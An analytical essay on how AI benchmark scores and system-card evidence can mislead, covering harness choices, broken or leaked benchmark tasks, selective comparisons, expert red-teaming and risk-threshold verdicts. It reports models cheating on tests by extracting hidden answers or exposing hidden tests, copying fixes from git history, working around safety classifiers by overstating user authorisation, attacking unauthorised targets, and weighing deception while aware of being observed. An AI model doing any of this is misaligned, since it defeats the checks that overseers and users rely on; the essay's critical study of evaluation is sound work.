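Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate the difference between models. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread after the launch was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage used it. In the Standard harness, the comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. This is still a large improvement, but about 40% of the gap in the widely shared comparison came from the change of harness.

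A harness can also change which company is ahead. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, the developers' own figures were 57.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 53.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, ran both models in the same simple command-line harness for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% and Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%. In Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness, GPT-5.4 scored 54.7%, about halfway between its shared-harness and reported scores. The 95% margin on the benchmark's 731 tasks is about 3.6 points, so part of each gap could be chance, but a reader relying on the developers' figures would have expected the wrong model to lead in the shared harness.

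### Whether cheating counts

METR measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs. To estimate it, METR gives a model software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more than any public model METR had evaluated in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it put code into its interim submissions to expose the hidden tests.

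METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also published the other possibilities.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The numbers are this unstable because METR has few long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, so reclassifying a handful of results moves the whole long-task end of the curve.

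None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that copies the answer hasn't shown whether it can do the task, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Leaving such attempts out discards data on the tasks that matter most here. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It based its judgment that Sol was not far ahead of other models on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. If METR had followed its usual practice and published only "11.3 hours", the figure would have been correct under METR's rules, but most readers would have trusted it too much.

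### Broken tasks and leaked answers

Even when the model, harness and scoring rule are held constant, the tasks may be faulty. SWE-bench takes its tasks from bugs that people have already fixed in open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its fix passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI knew in 2024 that some of these tasks were unfair, so it had engineers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewers per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

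OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that the cleaned set had serious faults too. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and they found material problems in 59.4% of them. Some tests require details that the task description never mentions. One looks for a function called get_annotation, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Other tests check for work beyond what the description covers. In one task, a model has to fix three bugs when the description covers only one.

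The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked because a model struggled with them, not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. If none of those 82 could be solved, the highest possible score would be about 84%, not far above the best score at the time, 80.9%. The audit was also less likely to catch tasks whose tests accept a wrong fix, because those tasks would tend to look like successes and escape review.

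But models do solve some of the near-impossible tasks, which is how OpenAI first noticed contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, and the model recalled it from the project's release notes in its written reasoning. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. For certain tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem description word for word. OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks for which each model could do this. Contamination and bad tests make each other worse, because a model is most likely to pass a test for an unstated detail if it has seen the answer.

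OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, and a few months later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, which software agents and human engineers then checked separately. The agents judged 200 to be broken and the engineers 249, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole set and rates 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. By then, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model could hardly score 80% if 30% of the tasks were impossible, so models must be passing some of the broken ones, partly because some are so lenient that an incomplete fix passes.

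Models can also pass by copying. CAIS found that they could look up the human fix in a project's git history, the record of past changes stored with the code, or download the repaired version. It hid the history and blocked the relevant websites before its own runs, but warned that these measures might not be comprehensive. Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog, reports a test by the software company Cursor in which Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix for 63% of the tasks it solved. Without the history and with restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Copying inflated the score by much less than the 63% suggests, because the model must still have solved about three-quarters of the retrieved tasks, either by working them out or by remembering the fixes from training.

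Even a benchmark made of new, unpublished problems that experts have reviewed can contain many errors. Mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems for the benchmark, and other mathematicians checked them. After second reviews of a random sample, Epoch AI estimated that about one problem in 20 needed correcting. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected June version changed 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total.

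The corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts. We would expect this if wrong answer keys lowered all the models' scores at about the same rate. The old scores were therefore a fair guide to how the models ranked, but they measured each model's ability poorly. Comparing a score on the old version with one on the new doesn't measure progress.

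### Choosing what to compare

The benchmark table published with a new model can mislead even when every number in it is correct. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan's July 2024 article in the magazine Asterisk, gives several examples. In one, Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with the scores OpenAI had published for GPT-4 a year earlier. OpenAI had since released better versions, and the later GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where both had results. Chan still thought Opus was slightly better in practice, and he noted that it is hard for one company to find current figures for another's model.

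OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o gave its MMLU score as 88.7%, using a prompt that had the model reason step by step. The other models' scores came from tests without that prompt. Tested the same way as the other models, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which reduces its lead over Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4. A caption mentioned GPT-4o's prompt but not that the other models were tested without it. OpenAI also included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3, and Chan wondered whether GPT-4o did worse than Opus on the missing ones. He advised readers to believe the specific claims in an announcement, which are almost always correct, and to doubt the headline.

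Developers still choose comparisons in much the same way. Google published a 217-page safety and security report with Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026. Mowshowitz complained that it compares Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always wins. He found this clearest in the results on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Either model is a reasonable baseline, since Flash is more recent and Pro is from the larger line, so the objection is only to switching between them. Google could answer it by reporting both models on every measure, which would require only a few runs of models it already has.

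Developers also choose which benchmark scores to publish. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that neither the announcement nor the system card for GPT-6 Astra included GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work in 44 occupations, although OpenAI's president welcomed the "AGI era" at the launch. A missing score is weak evidence of a low one, but since OpenAI designed GDPval to measure this kind of ability, it either knows how the model scored or chose not to run the test.

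Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* lists the nine benchmarks OpenAI charted for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Most of the charts plot score against cost. On most of them, Anthropic's best models reach about the same scores as OpenAI's, but at a much higher price. Mowshowitz considers the selection flattering to OpenAI, particularly the first chart, where Claude Fable 5.2 runs at its most expensive setting for no apparent benefit. Some other charts show only OpenAI's models.

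Journalists add their own mismatches when they merge tables from several companies. Singh's *Fugu vs GLM-5.2 vs Mythos*, published by Business Standard in July 2026, presents one such comparison and explains its flaws. The Anthropic column combines results from three models: Mythos, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. Fugu, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, coordinates several other companies' models rather than being a single model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions, Fugu's score is from a test without tools, while the other two scores are from tests with them.

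Unreported runs are harder to spot than a missing benchmark, because readers can't tell from a score alone whether it came from a single run or was the best of several. If a model has a 60% chance of solving each of 43 problems, and its developer runs the test five times and publishes only the best result, the published score will average about 69%.

The launch of GPT-6 Astra gave outsiders a rare look at how a developer can change its published scores. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI多次修改GPT-6 Astra基准测试数据，部分成绩一度大幅变化* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Fortune, OpenAI put its announcement online on 3 September, took it down and restored it about two hours later. Copies in the Internet Archive show a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra in the early versions and 2% in the restored one. Four other measures also changed. Some of the later figures were better for Astra, and some were worse for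 Anthropic's models.

OpenAI said that the takedown was unrelated to the scores. It said that most results vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the harness and the run, and that it had corrected the figures to give its best estimate. That may well be true, but for a rate this low, a few points is the difference between one error in 24 answers and one in 50. The explanation also implies that OpenAI published a single figure when it knew of a range. A developer could avoid the suspicion by publishing the range or the number of runs.

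### What an independent rerun can settle

An outsider with access to a model can check an announced score by running the public benchmark on it. But *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results and found that for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only the developer or only an outsider had reported a score. In 94 of the 181 groups of results where several organisations had reported on the same measure, the scores differed by more than 5%. That threshold ignores sampling error, so some of the disagreement on small benchmarks is due to chance.

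Reruns are most useful for comparing models under the same conditions. ARC Prize, Epoch, CAIS and Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many benchmarks into an index, each test models from several developers in a common setup. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index in November at its maximum setting, but at the next setting down it scored 62, level with its rivals. That puts OpenAI's charts in context without relying on OpenAI or Anthropic. Organisations like these can also drop a benchmark that has stopped working. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings before OpenAI's audit, after finding that some models were copying fixes from the projects' histories.

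A developer's published score can be accurate even if a rerun gives a different result. CAIS got 54.7% for GPT-5.4 in Codex, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%. The difference could have come from luck, time limits, the blocked copying or a detail of OpenAI's setup. To find out which, CAIS would need OpenAI's exact configuration and its record of each attempt. Outsiders could not try to reproduce o3-mini's higher FrontierMath score because they didn't know what OpenAI had done to get it.

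Some tests are entirely private. In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a new evaluation, which it built and ran itself, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task attacks targets it doesn't have permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. If a model has no failures in n independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 trials and 30% for ten. To interpret Astra's result, readers would need to know n and what the tasks were.

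Access to the harness can also be partial. ARC Prize could run the Provider Adapter, but the reasoning passed between requests is opaque, so ARC Prize can verify the 99.9% score without seeing all of the work that produced it. Reproducing a score doesn't correct flaws in the test. Even if ten laboratories agreed on a score for SWE-Bench Pro, about 30% of its tasks would still be broken.

Two sources can also use the same term for different things. The security company Gray Swan runs the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers reward hacking, where a model pursues a high score instead of the actual goal. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of all over 25 scenarios, at 0.8%, compared with 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Mowshowitz, who gathered users' reactions to Astra, warns of various forms of reward hacking and says that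 the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. Both can be right, because Gray Swan counted rule-breaking in its own scenarios, while the users were describing ordinary work, where nobody had written down the rules.

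## Qualitative evidence in system cards

Users of GPT-6.2 Astra noticed reward hacking that a test with 25 fixed scenarios had mostly missed. Developers also collect impressions like these by asking red-teamers what they found, having experts rate the model's work, surveying their own staff, and reading transcripts of what a model wrote and did. Much of what they publish from this includes numbers, but a virologist's score of 2 out of 4 is still an opinion rather than a measurement, and so is an average of several people's scores.

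### Red-teamers' accounts

Before releasing Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic had specialists in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity try to develop dangerous scenarios with the model's help. They mostly used an earlier version without safeguards, to avoid refusals. Afterwards they described how it had performed.

According to their accounts, the model began with an optimistic plan and told users that practical obstacles were no problem, then readily revised the plan when users challenged it. Some of its figures turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. A benchmark with fixed questions could hardly show this, because the outcome depends on how the user responds. This also matters for assessing risk, because it suggests that a novice gets less from the model than its fluent answers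 imply.

The experts also rated uplift on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). The biologists' median rating was 2 (saves an expert meaningful time). Two chemistry experts gave the model a 3 (comparable to a knowledgeable specialist), and a third gave it a 0. The chemists' average of 2 hides this disagreement, but Anthropic published a chart of the individual ratings that shows it. With so few experts, though, nobody can tell whether the third chemist had a harder scenario, used the model badly or knew more.

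Red-teaming results depend heavily on the skill of the red-teamers. Esvelt (2025), a biologist at MIT, had early access to an unpublished report on a new biological hazard, and used it to test people on a question whose answer they could not look up. Ten trained biologists with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 28 on his marking scheme, and two with only web search scored 43, though with groups this small the difference could easily be chance. The same model reasoned correctly when one of the report's authors prompted it.

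A reader who saw only the trial might wrongly conclude that the model had nothing to offer, and one who saw only the author's session might wrongly conclude that anyone could get the answer from it. The author already knew where the reasoning should lead and could tell a good intermediate step from a bad one. Expert red-teaming is therefore best at showing what a model can do for a skilled user. Showing how many people could get the same help requires a second group of ordinary users.

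### Transcripts chosen for publication

A transcript can show that a test is wrong. In one benchmark, the model acts as an airline's customer service agent, and the expected response to a customer who wants to change a basic economy booking is to refuse, because the airline doesn't allow changes to those tickets. Claude Opus 4.5 instead upgraded the cabin first and then changed the flights, which the score alone would have recorded as a failure. *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (dave.engineer, 2025) quotes Anthropic's description of this as an "insightful (and legitimate)" solution.

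However, Anthropic chose this example, and it makes the model look good. Readers can't tell whether the benchmark generally underrates Opus 4.5 without knowing how many of the model's other failures were also good solutions. An airline might also consider this solution a loophole rather than an insight, as Anthropic did.

Some published transcripts are less flattering. Mowshowitz's review of Google's safety report quotes Gemini 4 Argon reasoning about whether to hijack a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Argon decided against it because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". A test that counted hijackings would have recorded this as good behaviour. The transcript suggests that the model was thinking about researchers who might be watching, which is a form of evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is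 being tested). Mowshowitz notes that evaluation awareness is much higher in Argon, but a single quotation can't show how often it affects the model's behaviour.

To judge how common a behaviour is, readers need its rate as well as a transcript. Anthropic gave a rate when it described how Mythos 5.1 behaved inside the company. Its monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. That would still allow for almost a thousand cases in ten million completions, but readers at least know that the cases were rare enough that Anthropic had to search for them.

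### Ratings and testimonials

Developers often ask experts to judge work for which there is no answer key, such as a scientific hypothesis. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*, Anthropic's scientists compared molecular biology hypotheses from Mythos 5 and the company's Opus models without knowing which model had written each one. They preferred those from Mythos 5 about 80% of the time.

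Hiding the source makes it harder for the scientists to favour the new model, although they may still recognise its style. The 80% measures how often they preferred one Claude model's hypotheses to another's, so it doesn't show that the hypotheses were true, or better than a scientist's. An independent study did support one of the hypotheses, which is stronger evidence but only a single case. Anthropic's protein designers also said that Mythos 5 had made parts of their work ten times faster. This figure is weaker evidence than the 80% because it relies on the designers' estimate of how long the work would have taken without the model.

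Customers and partners also have a stake in the result. Help Net Security quotes an engineer at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, who called Mythos 5.2 "astonishingly good" and said it had roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 when searching for vulnerabilities. Mozilla is well placed to judge, because it had spent the year looking for bugs in Firefox with successive Claude models. But it had also worked closely with Anthropic throughout, and a company is unlikely to promote a comment from a disappointed partner. The doubling would be good evidence if Mozilla published the number of confirmed bugs from each search and the effort each took.

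### The biology exercise for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's biology exercises combine several of these methods. In the Mythos 5.1 exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in using language models. The pairs had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Anthropic wanted to know whether the general microbiologists, with the model's help, could match the plant disease experts.

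The same independent experts graded all the submissions. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which submissions came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This comparison is informative because the two groups did the same task under the same conditions. However, it included only five teams, and all of them had the model, so it can't show how much the model contributed.

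For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported on two scenarios with 16 participants each, one about bacteriophages and one about rare-earth elements. Both again had a 16-hour time limit. Mowshowitz quotes the main results from the system card.

| Published result | Figure | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who said they could not have finished in time without the model | 13 of 16 (bacteriophages), 14 of 16 (rare earths) | A count of opinions about a case nobody tested |
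| Time needed to reproduce the submissions without the model | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 | Graders' estimate |
| Highest feasibility score for any report so far | 3 out of 10 | Graders' rating of work they had read |
| "Subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" | None | Description with examples |

Only the time limit and the number of people are measurements in the ordinary sense. The participants' answers give little information about how much the model helped, because a task that takes three days without it and one that takes three years are both impossible to finish in 16 hours.

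They are also a poor way to follow progress. In the crop exercise, seven of nine participants (78%) had said that the task would have been impossible without the model, compared with 81% in the bacteriophage scenario. If we treat the participants as a random sample, the 95% intervals are about 45% to 94% and 57% to 93%, respectively. Even these intervals are too narrow, because teammates share an experience and probably influence each other's answers.

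The graders estimated that reproducing what the teams had handed in with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days. Sixteen hours is two working days, so taken literally, people would need 7.5 times as long without Mythos 5.2, compared with about four times as long without Opus 5.5. This seems to show much more progress, but the estimate would also rise if Mythos 5.2 led the teams to write longer reports with more computation, even if the plans were no better. To judge the increase, a reader would need to know how far the graders disagreed and whether the same people graded both models on the same scenarios.

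The feasibility score is probably the most useful figure for judging danger, because the graders were scoring actual reports and did not have to estimate what would have happened without the model. Together with the estimate of 15 days, the maximum feasibility score of 3 out of 10 suggests that the model helps people produce a lot of work quickly, but that experts doubt the resulting plans would succeed. The report with the highest overall score came from a team with bacteriophage expertise, so knowledge of the field still seems to have been valuable.

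Anthropic's written account gave a second example of poor judgement besides the shallow citations. The model overestimated how new a minor variation on existing research was. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at supporting literature review and computational analysis, but poor at judging novelty and at telling which technical details mattered. The teams also had significant trouble with the software and tools around the model, which Anthropic did not necessarily attribute to the model. The same model might have scored higher with better tools.

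Mowshowitz considers the results a modest improvement and agrees that they don't show a dangerous jump. He is less sure the method would provide warning in time, because someone could find a way around the model's typical failures between exercises.

Researchers can measure uplift more directly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an earlier Anthropic trial with groups of eight to ten people, who had up to two days to draft a plan for a task related to biological weapons. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. Graders still had to use their judgement, but Anthropic could observe how people did without the model instead of guessing. The institute listed no such trial for any of the six other developers it covered.

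Developers can also count mistakes. In Anthropic's uplift trial for Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, people wrote virology protocols. *Section 2*, hugobowne's unofficial summary of the system card, gives an average of 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. A critical failure is easier to define than indispensable help, and others could check the count. But people did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, which suggests that differences of about one failure may be due to who took part.

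### Asking staff whether a model could replace a colleague

Anthropic's safety policy used to include a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. There is no benchmark for this, because a researcher's job includes choosing what to work on, noticing that a plan has failed and keeping a project going for weeks. Anthropic therefore asked people who delegate real work to the model every day, since they see how well it does these things.

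In November 2025, Anthropic surveyed 18 technical employees about Claude Opus 4.5, most of them among the company's heaviest users of its coding tool, Claude Code. None thought the model had reached the threshold. Two described it as close to a complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, though with important limitations.

In February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to the software and tools around it. The headline result was that none of them believed it could, but at first three had said this was likely and two that it was already possible. Some of these five had also given answers that seemed inconsistent with that view, such as that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each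 had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

The follow-up was reasonable, since the five may well have misunderstood the question, and Anthropic disclosed the original answers. But as described, it covered only the people who had said yes, the answer that would have been a problem for the company. Those who said no may also have misunderstood the question, for example by picturing a more senior researcher, but the follow-up could only lower the number of yes answers. It also meant that employees had to defend an inconvenient opinion to their employer. It would have been fairer to define "entry-level researcher" more exactly and ask all 16 again, preferably through someone outside the company.

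METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of Anthropic's February risk report, notes that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy, meaning that it scored too high for the tests to rule anything out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on this survey of 16 employees. They thought the model could not easily replace junior researchers at Anthropic, and from this the company argued that there was very little risk of the model automating any kind of research and development.

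A larger survey would not have helped much. Anthropic needed to know whether the model could do the job, not what share of its staff believed it could, and all 16 respondents could have been wrong for the same reason. Researchers may be slow to believe that a machine can replace them, and employees of an AI company may be too impressed by its products. They also know that their answers could affect the release. Anthropic could instead have given the model a sample of the assignments that new researchers had received in their first few months, and had supervisors grade the results without knowing who had done the work.

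### Weaknesses seen in use

Descriptions of a model's weaknesses may be the most consequential qualitative evidence in recent system cards. The weaknesses Anthropic lists for Mythos 5.1 in biology include weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. These were central to its decision that the model was below the higher of its two biology thresholds. Three weeks later, Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5.5 card that the new model had not improved on several of these weaknesses, and reached the same decision about it.

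A test score doesn't explain why a model fails. If a model gets 60%, someone who has read its work can say whether it lost the other 40% through careless arithmetic, which a second check would catch, or through failing to see which problem is important. But if a written description of weaknesses doesn't include failure rates, readers can't easily tell when a weakness has become too rare to be reassuring. A developer can also repeat last month's list of weaknesses with little effort.

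The weaknesses may also be specific to the version or setup that people used. Anthropic warned that the weaknesses it saw in Mythos 5.1 may be more pronounced in the version without safeguards, which the red-teamers had mostly used. If so, the list makes the released model seem less capable than it is. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic said that Opus 5 checks its own work unproductively and tends to expand tasks unnecessarily. Mowshowitz doubts that such limitations are lasting, and he makes a similar objection to the AI research limitations listed for Mythos 5.2. A developer could respond by reporting how the model performs after a serious attempt to work around the weakness.

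### Measured results in words

Some statements in system cards look qualitative only because the developer left out the numbers. In the 14-page model card for Gemini 4 Argon, Google wrote that the results of red-teaming "satisfied required launch thresholds". Google must have had both results and thresholds to write this, but the sentence gives neither. Readers learn that Argon met Google's thresholds, but not how strict they were or by how much it passed. Mowshowitz commented that this wording didn't make him feel great.

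Google also said that Argon resisted prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads, "in most test scenarios". A company that wants to let the model read its email needs the exact rate to judge whether the product is usable. Anthropic also described a result without a number when it announced that testers had found the 5.2 models to "communicate more clearly" than earlier ones. It could have counted how many testers thought so, but may never have done it.

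Publishing more numbers would not be enough to fix this. Mowshowitz also complains that Google's safety report often contains scores he had no way to interpret. A result is useful when readers know both the score and what would count as a good or bad one.

### Why some evidence stays qualitative, and how to report it

The best argument for qualitative evidence is that people notice new abilities before anyone has built a test for them, as happened with GPT-4 in ARC's experiment and Microsoft's *Sparks* paper. Existing tests also become less useful as models improve. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that AI models mostly scored below human experts on multiple-choice biology benchmarks in early 2023, but have since passed the experts and approached perfect scores on most of them. Anthropic's longer virology tasks have a similar problem. Mythos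 Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two of them, and the later Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. All four scores are above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable, so they give little indication of which model is more dangerous.

Even outside safety, differences in benchmark scores can be a poor guide to what users will notice. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5, it said that small score differences no longer reliably reflect differences in real work, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026). *Heiliger Dankgesang*, an essay about Opus 4.5 in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that benchmarks have only ever captured a small part of what a model is like, and that this part is shrinking. Outside reviewers rely on impressions too. Mowshowitz writes in *GPT 5.5* that he isn't confident OpenAI's tests would detect a new dangerous ability,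 and that he depends on the overall picture, including how people react to the model.

Developers still have reason to build tests. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique published on the forum LessWrong, warns that exercises that need expert judgement and subjective grading may become too slow as models improve. It also raises the concern that Anthropic had developed no new automated tests for its higher biology threshold since at least late May, and asks developers and outsiders to build them quickly. Anthropic's release schedule supports the warning about speed. The company released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within ten weeks, which leaves little time to recruit biologists, run an exercise and grade the results.

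Developers could report their qualitative evidence much better with little extra work. Most importantly, they could state how they chose which transcripts to read. Readers can generalise from "we read 50 transcripts drawn at random" but not from "we saw cases in which". Developers can still publish the most striking examples if they label them as such and state how many transcripts they searched.

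Then the developer can count. Suppose that two biologists independently read 50 randomly drawn sessions from an exercise and mark each one for whether the model made a serious error of judgement. Each of them finds errors in 30 sessions, and they agree about 42 of the 50. Two people who each marked 60% of the sessions at random would agree about 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), so their 84% agreement should be compared with that. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, divides the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement:

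κ = (0.84 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.67

The biologists agree fairly well, but they disagree about eight sessions, which shows how unclear the category's boundaries are. With these invented figures, "pervasive" would mean about 60%, and the developer could report in the next system card whether the share had fallen.

Readers also need to know who the raters are, what they know about the field, who pays them and whether they knew which model they were rating. Outside evaluators already normally disclose some of this. METR (2026) states in its summary for Opus 5.5 that it had ten business days of access and used five tasks, that the agreement was unpaid, and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. A similar paragraph about each group of experts would make the ratings in a system card much easier to weigh.

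Full transcripts would let readers check a description. Developers often can't publish them for biology red-teaming, because a record of an expert guiding a model towards a weapon would itself be dangerous. The crop exercise was about preventing harm, so Anthropic could probably publish more of its record after checking it for hazardous information. An outside reviewer could read a random sample of the unpublished transcripts in confidence and publish counts of what they found.

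## From test results to a verdict on a risk threshold

After the tests, a developer has to decide whether its model has reached one of the capability thresholds in its safety policy. If the verdict is that it hasn't, the company can release the model without the stronger safeguards, so this verdict needs a good argument. The argument has four premises, although system cards seldom set them out together:

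1. The harm that the threshold describes requires a certain ability.
2. The test measures that ability.
3. The testers got the model to perform at full strength.
4. The result is below the level at which the ability would matter.

OpenAI reasoned in roughly this way about GPT-6 Astra and biology. Its Critical threshold covers a model that can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new biological threat, or that can carry out the whole engineering cycle without people. OpenAI assumes that this work requires, among other things, predicting how changes to a protein or virus affect what it does. In one test, Astra received measurements for 5,000 variants of the shell of AAV, a virus that researchers use to deliver gene therapy, and predicted how well 1,100 others would package. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, where 1 would be a perfect ordering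 and 0 no relationship. A simple baseline scores 0.288, and OpenAI's "indicative threshold" was 0.600. Astra also fell short on three other tests of this kind, and OpenAI concluded that the model was below Critical.

### Where the argument can fail

All four tests are about biological design, but an attacker faces other obstacles too. OpenAI's list of obstacles, which it refined at a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists, also includes creative ideas, laboratory work, operations and laboratory automation. An expert who is good at design but bad at laboratory work might get dangerous help from a model that fails every design test. OpenAI has started to test more of the list, and Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes two exploratory additions. In one, the model develops new methods for computational biology, and OpenAI grades their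 novelty separately from their accuracy. In the other, the model has to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and plan how to check the result.

A test may also measure something other than the ability its designers had in mind. ExploitBench consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 100% on it, even at the lowest effort OpenAI tried. But in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been asked to use, recalled a different published flaw, and broke in with that one. OpenAI warned that memory of old flaws may have inflated the scores. In a biology test that OpenAI is retiring, the model was supposed to pick out which of five proteins would bind to a target without knowing that only one would. Some unfinished versions worked this out from a setting whose name contained "single_true".

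An inflated score hardly weakens a verdict of "below the threshold", because the model's true ability is even lower. The dangerous mistake is to test a model at less than full strength. Astra scored 63.33% on 60 questions about tacit knowledge, the kind people pick up only by working in a laboratory. That was below OpenAI's threshold of 80%, but Astra had refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. These percentages imply 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Leaving out the refusals instead gives 38 correct answers out of 44, or 86%, so the unadjusted score would have wrongly placed the model below the threshold.

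Refusals are fairly easy to correct for, but other kinds of weak elicitation are not. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". In the GPT-6 Astra card, it instead called its results a lower bound, since better prompts, further training, longer runs or different tools could bring out more capability. "Lower bound" is the right description for a safety argument, because maximum effort maximizes only one setting and an attacker may be able to change others.

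A model's score can also depend on how much is spent running it. In one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, on designing RNA sequences, people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens. At the price of Fable 5.1, that many tokens cost $50, which would pay a specialist for well under half an hour. Anthropic could have shown how the score changed with a larger budget. If the score had levelled off, readers could be more confident that the model had reached its limit.

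### Numbers for a threshold written in words

Even if the tests are sound, someone has to decide how high a result is too high. OpenAI's High threshold covers a model that gives novices "meaningful assistance" in creating known severe threats. Anthropic's lower biology threshold, CB-1, similarly covers meaningful help for someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known weapon. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The chance has doubled, but 998 out of 1,000 novices still fail. Whether this help is meaningful depends on how many people would try and how much harm one success would do, which testing the model can't determine.

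For most of the tests it used to decide whether Astra had reached High, OpenAI set the indicative threshold at the score of a human expert at about the 80th percentile.

| Test | Threshold | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
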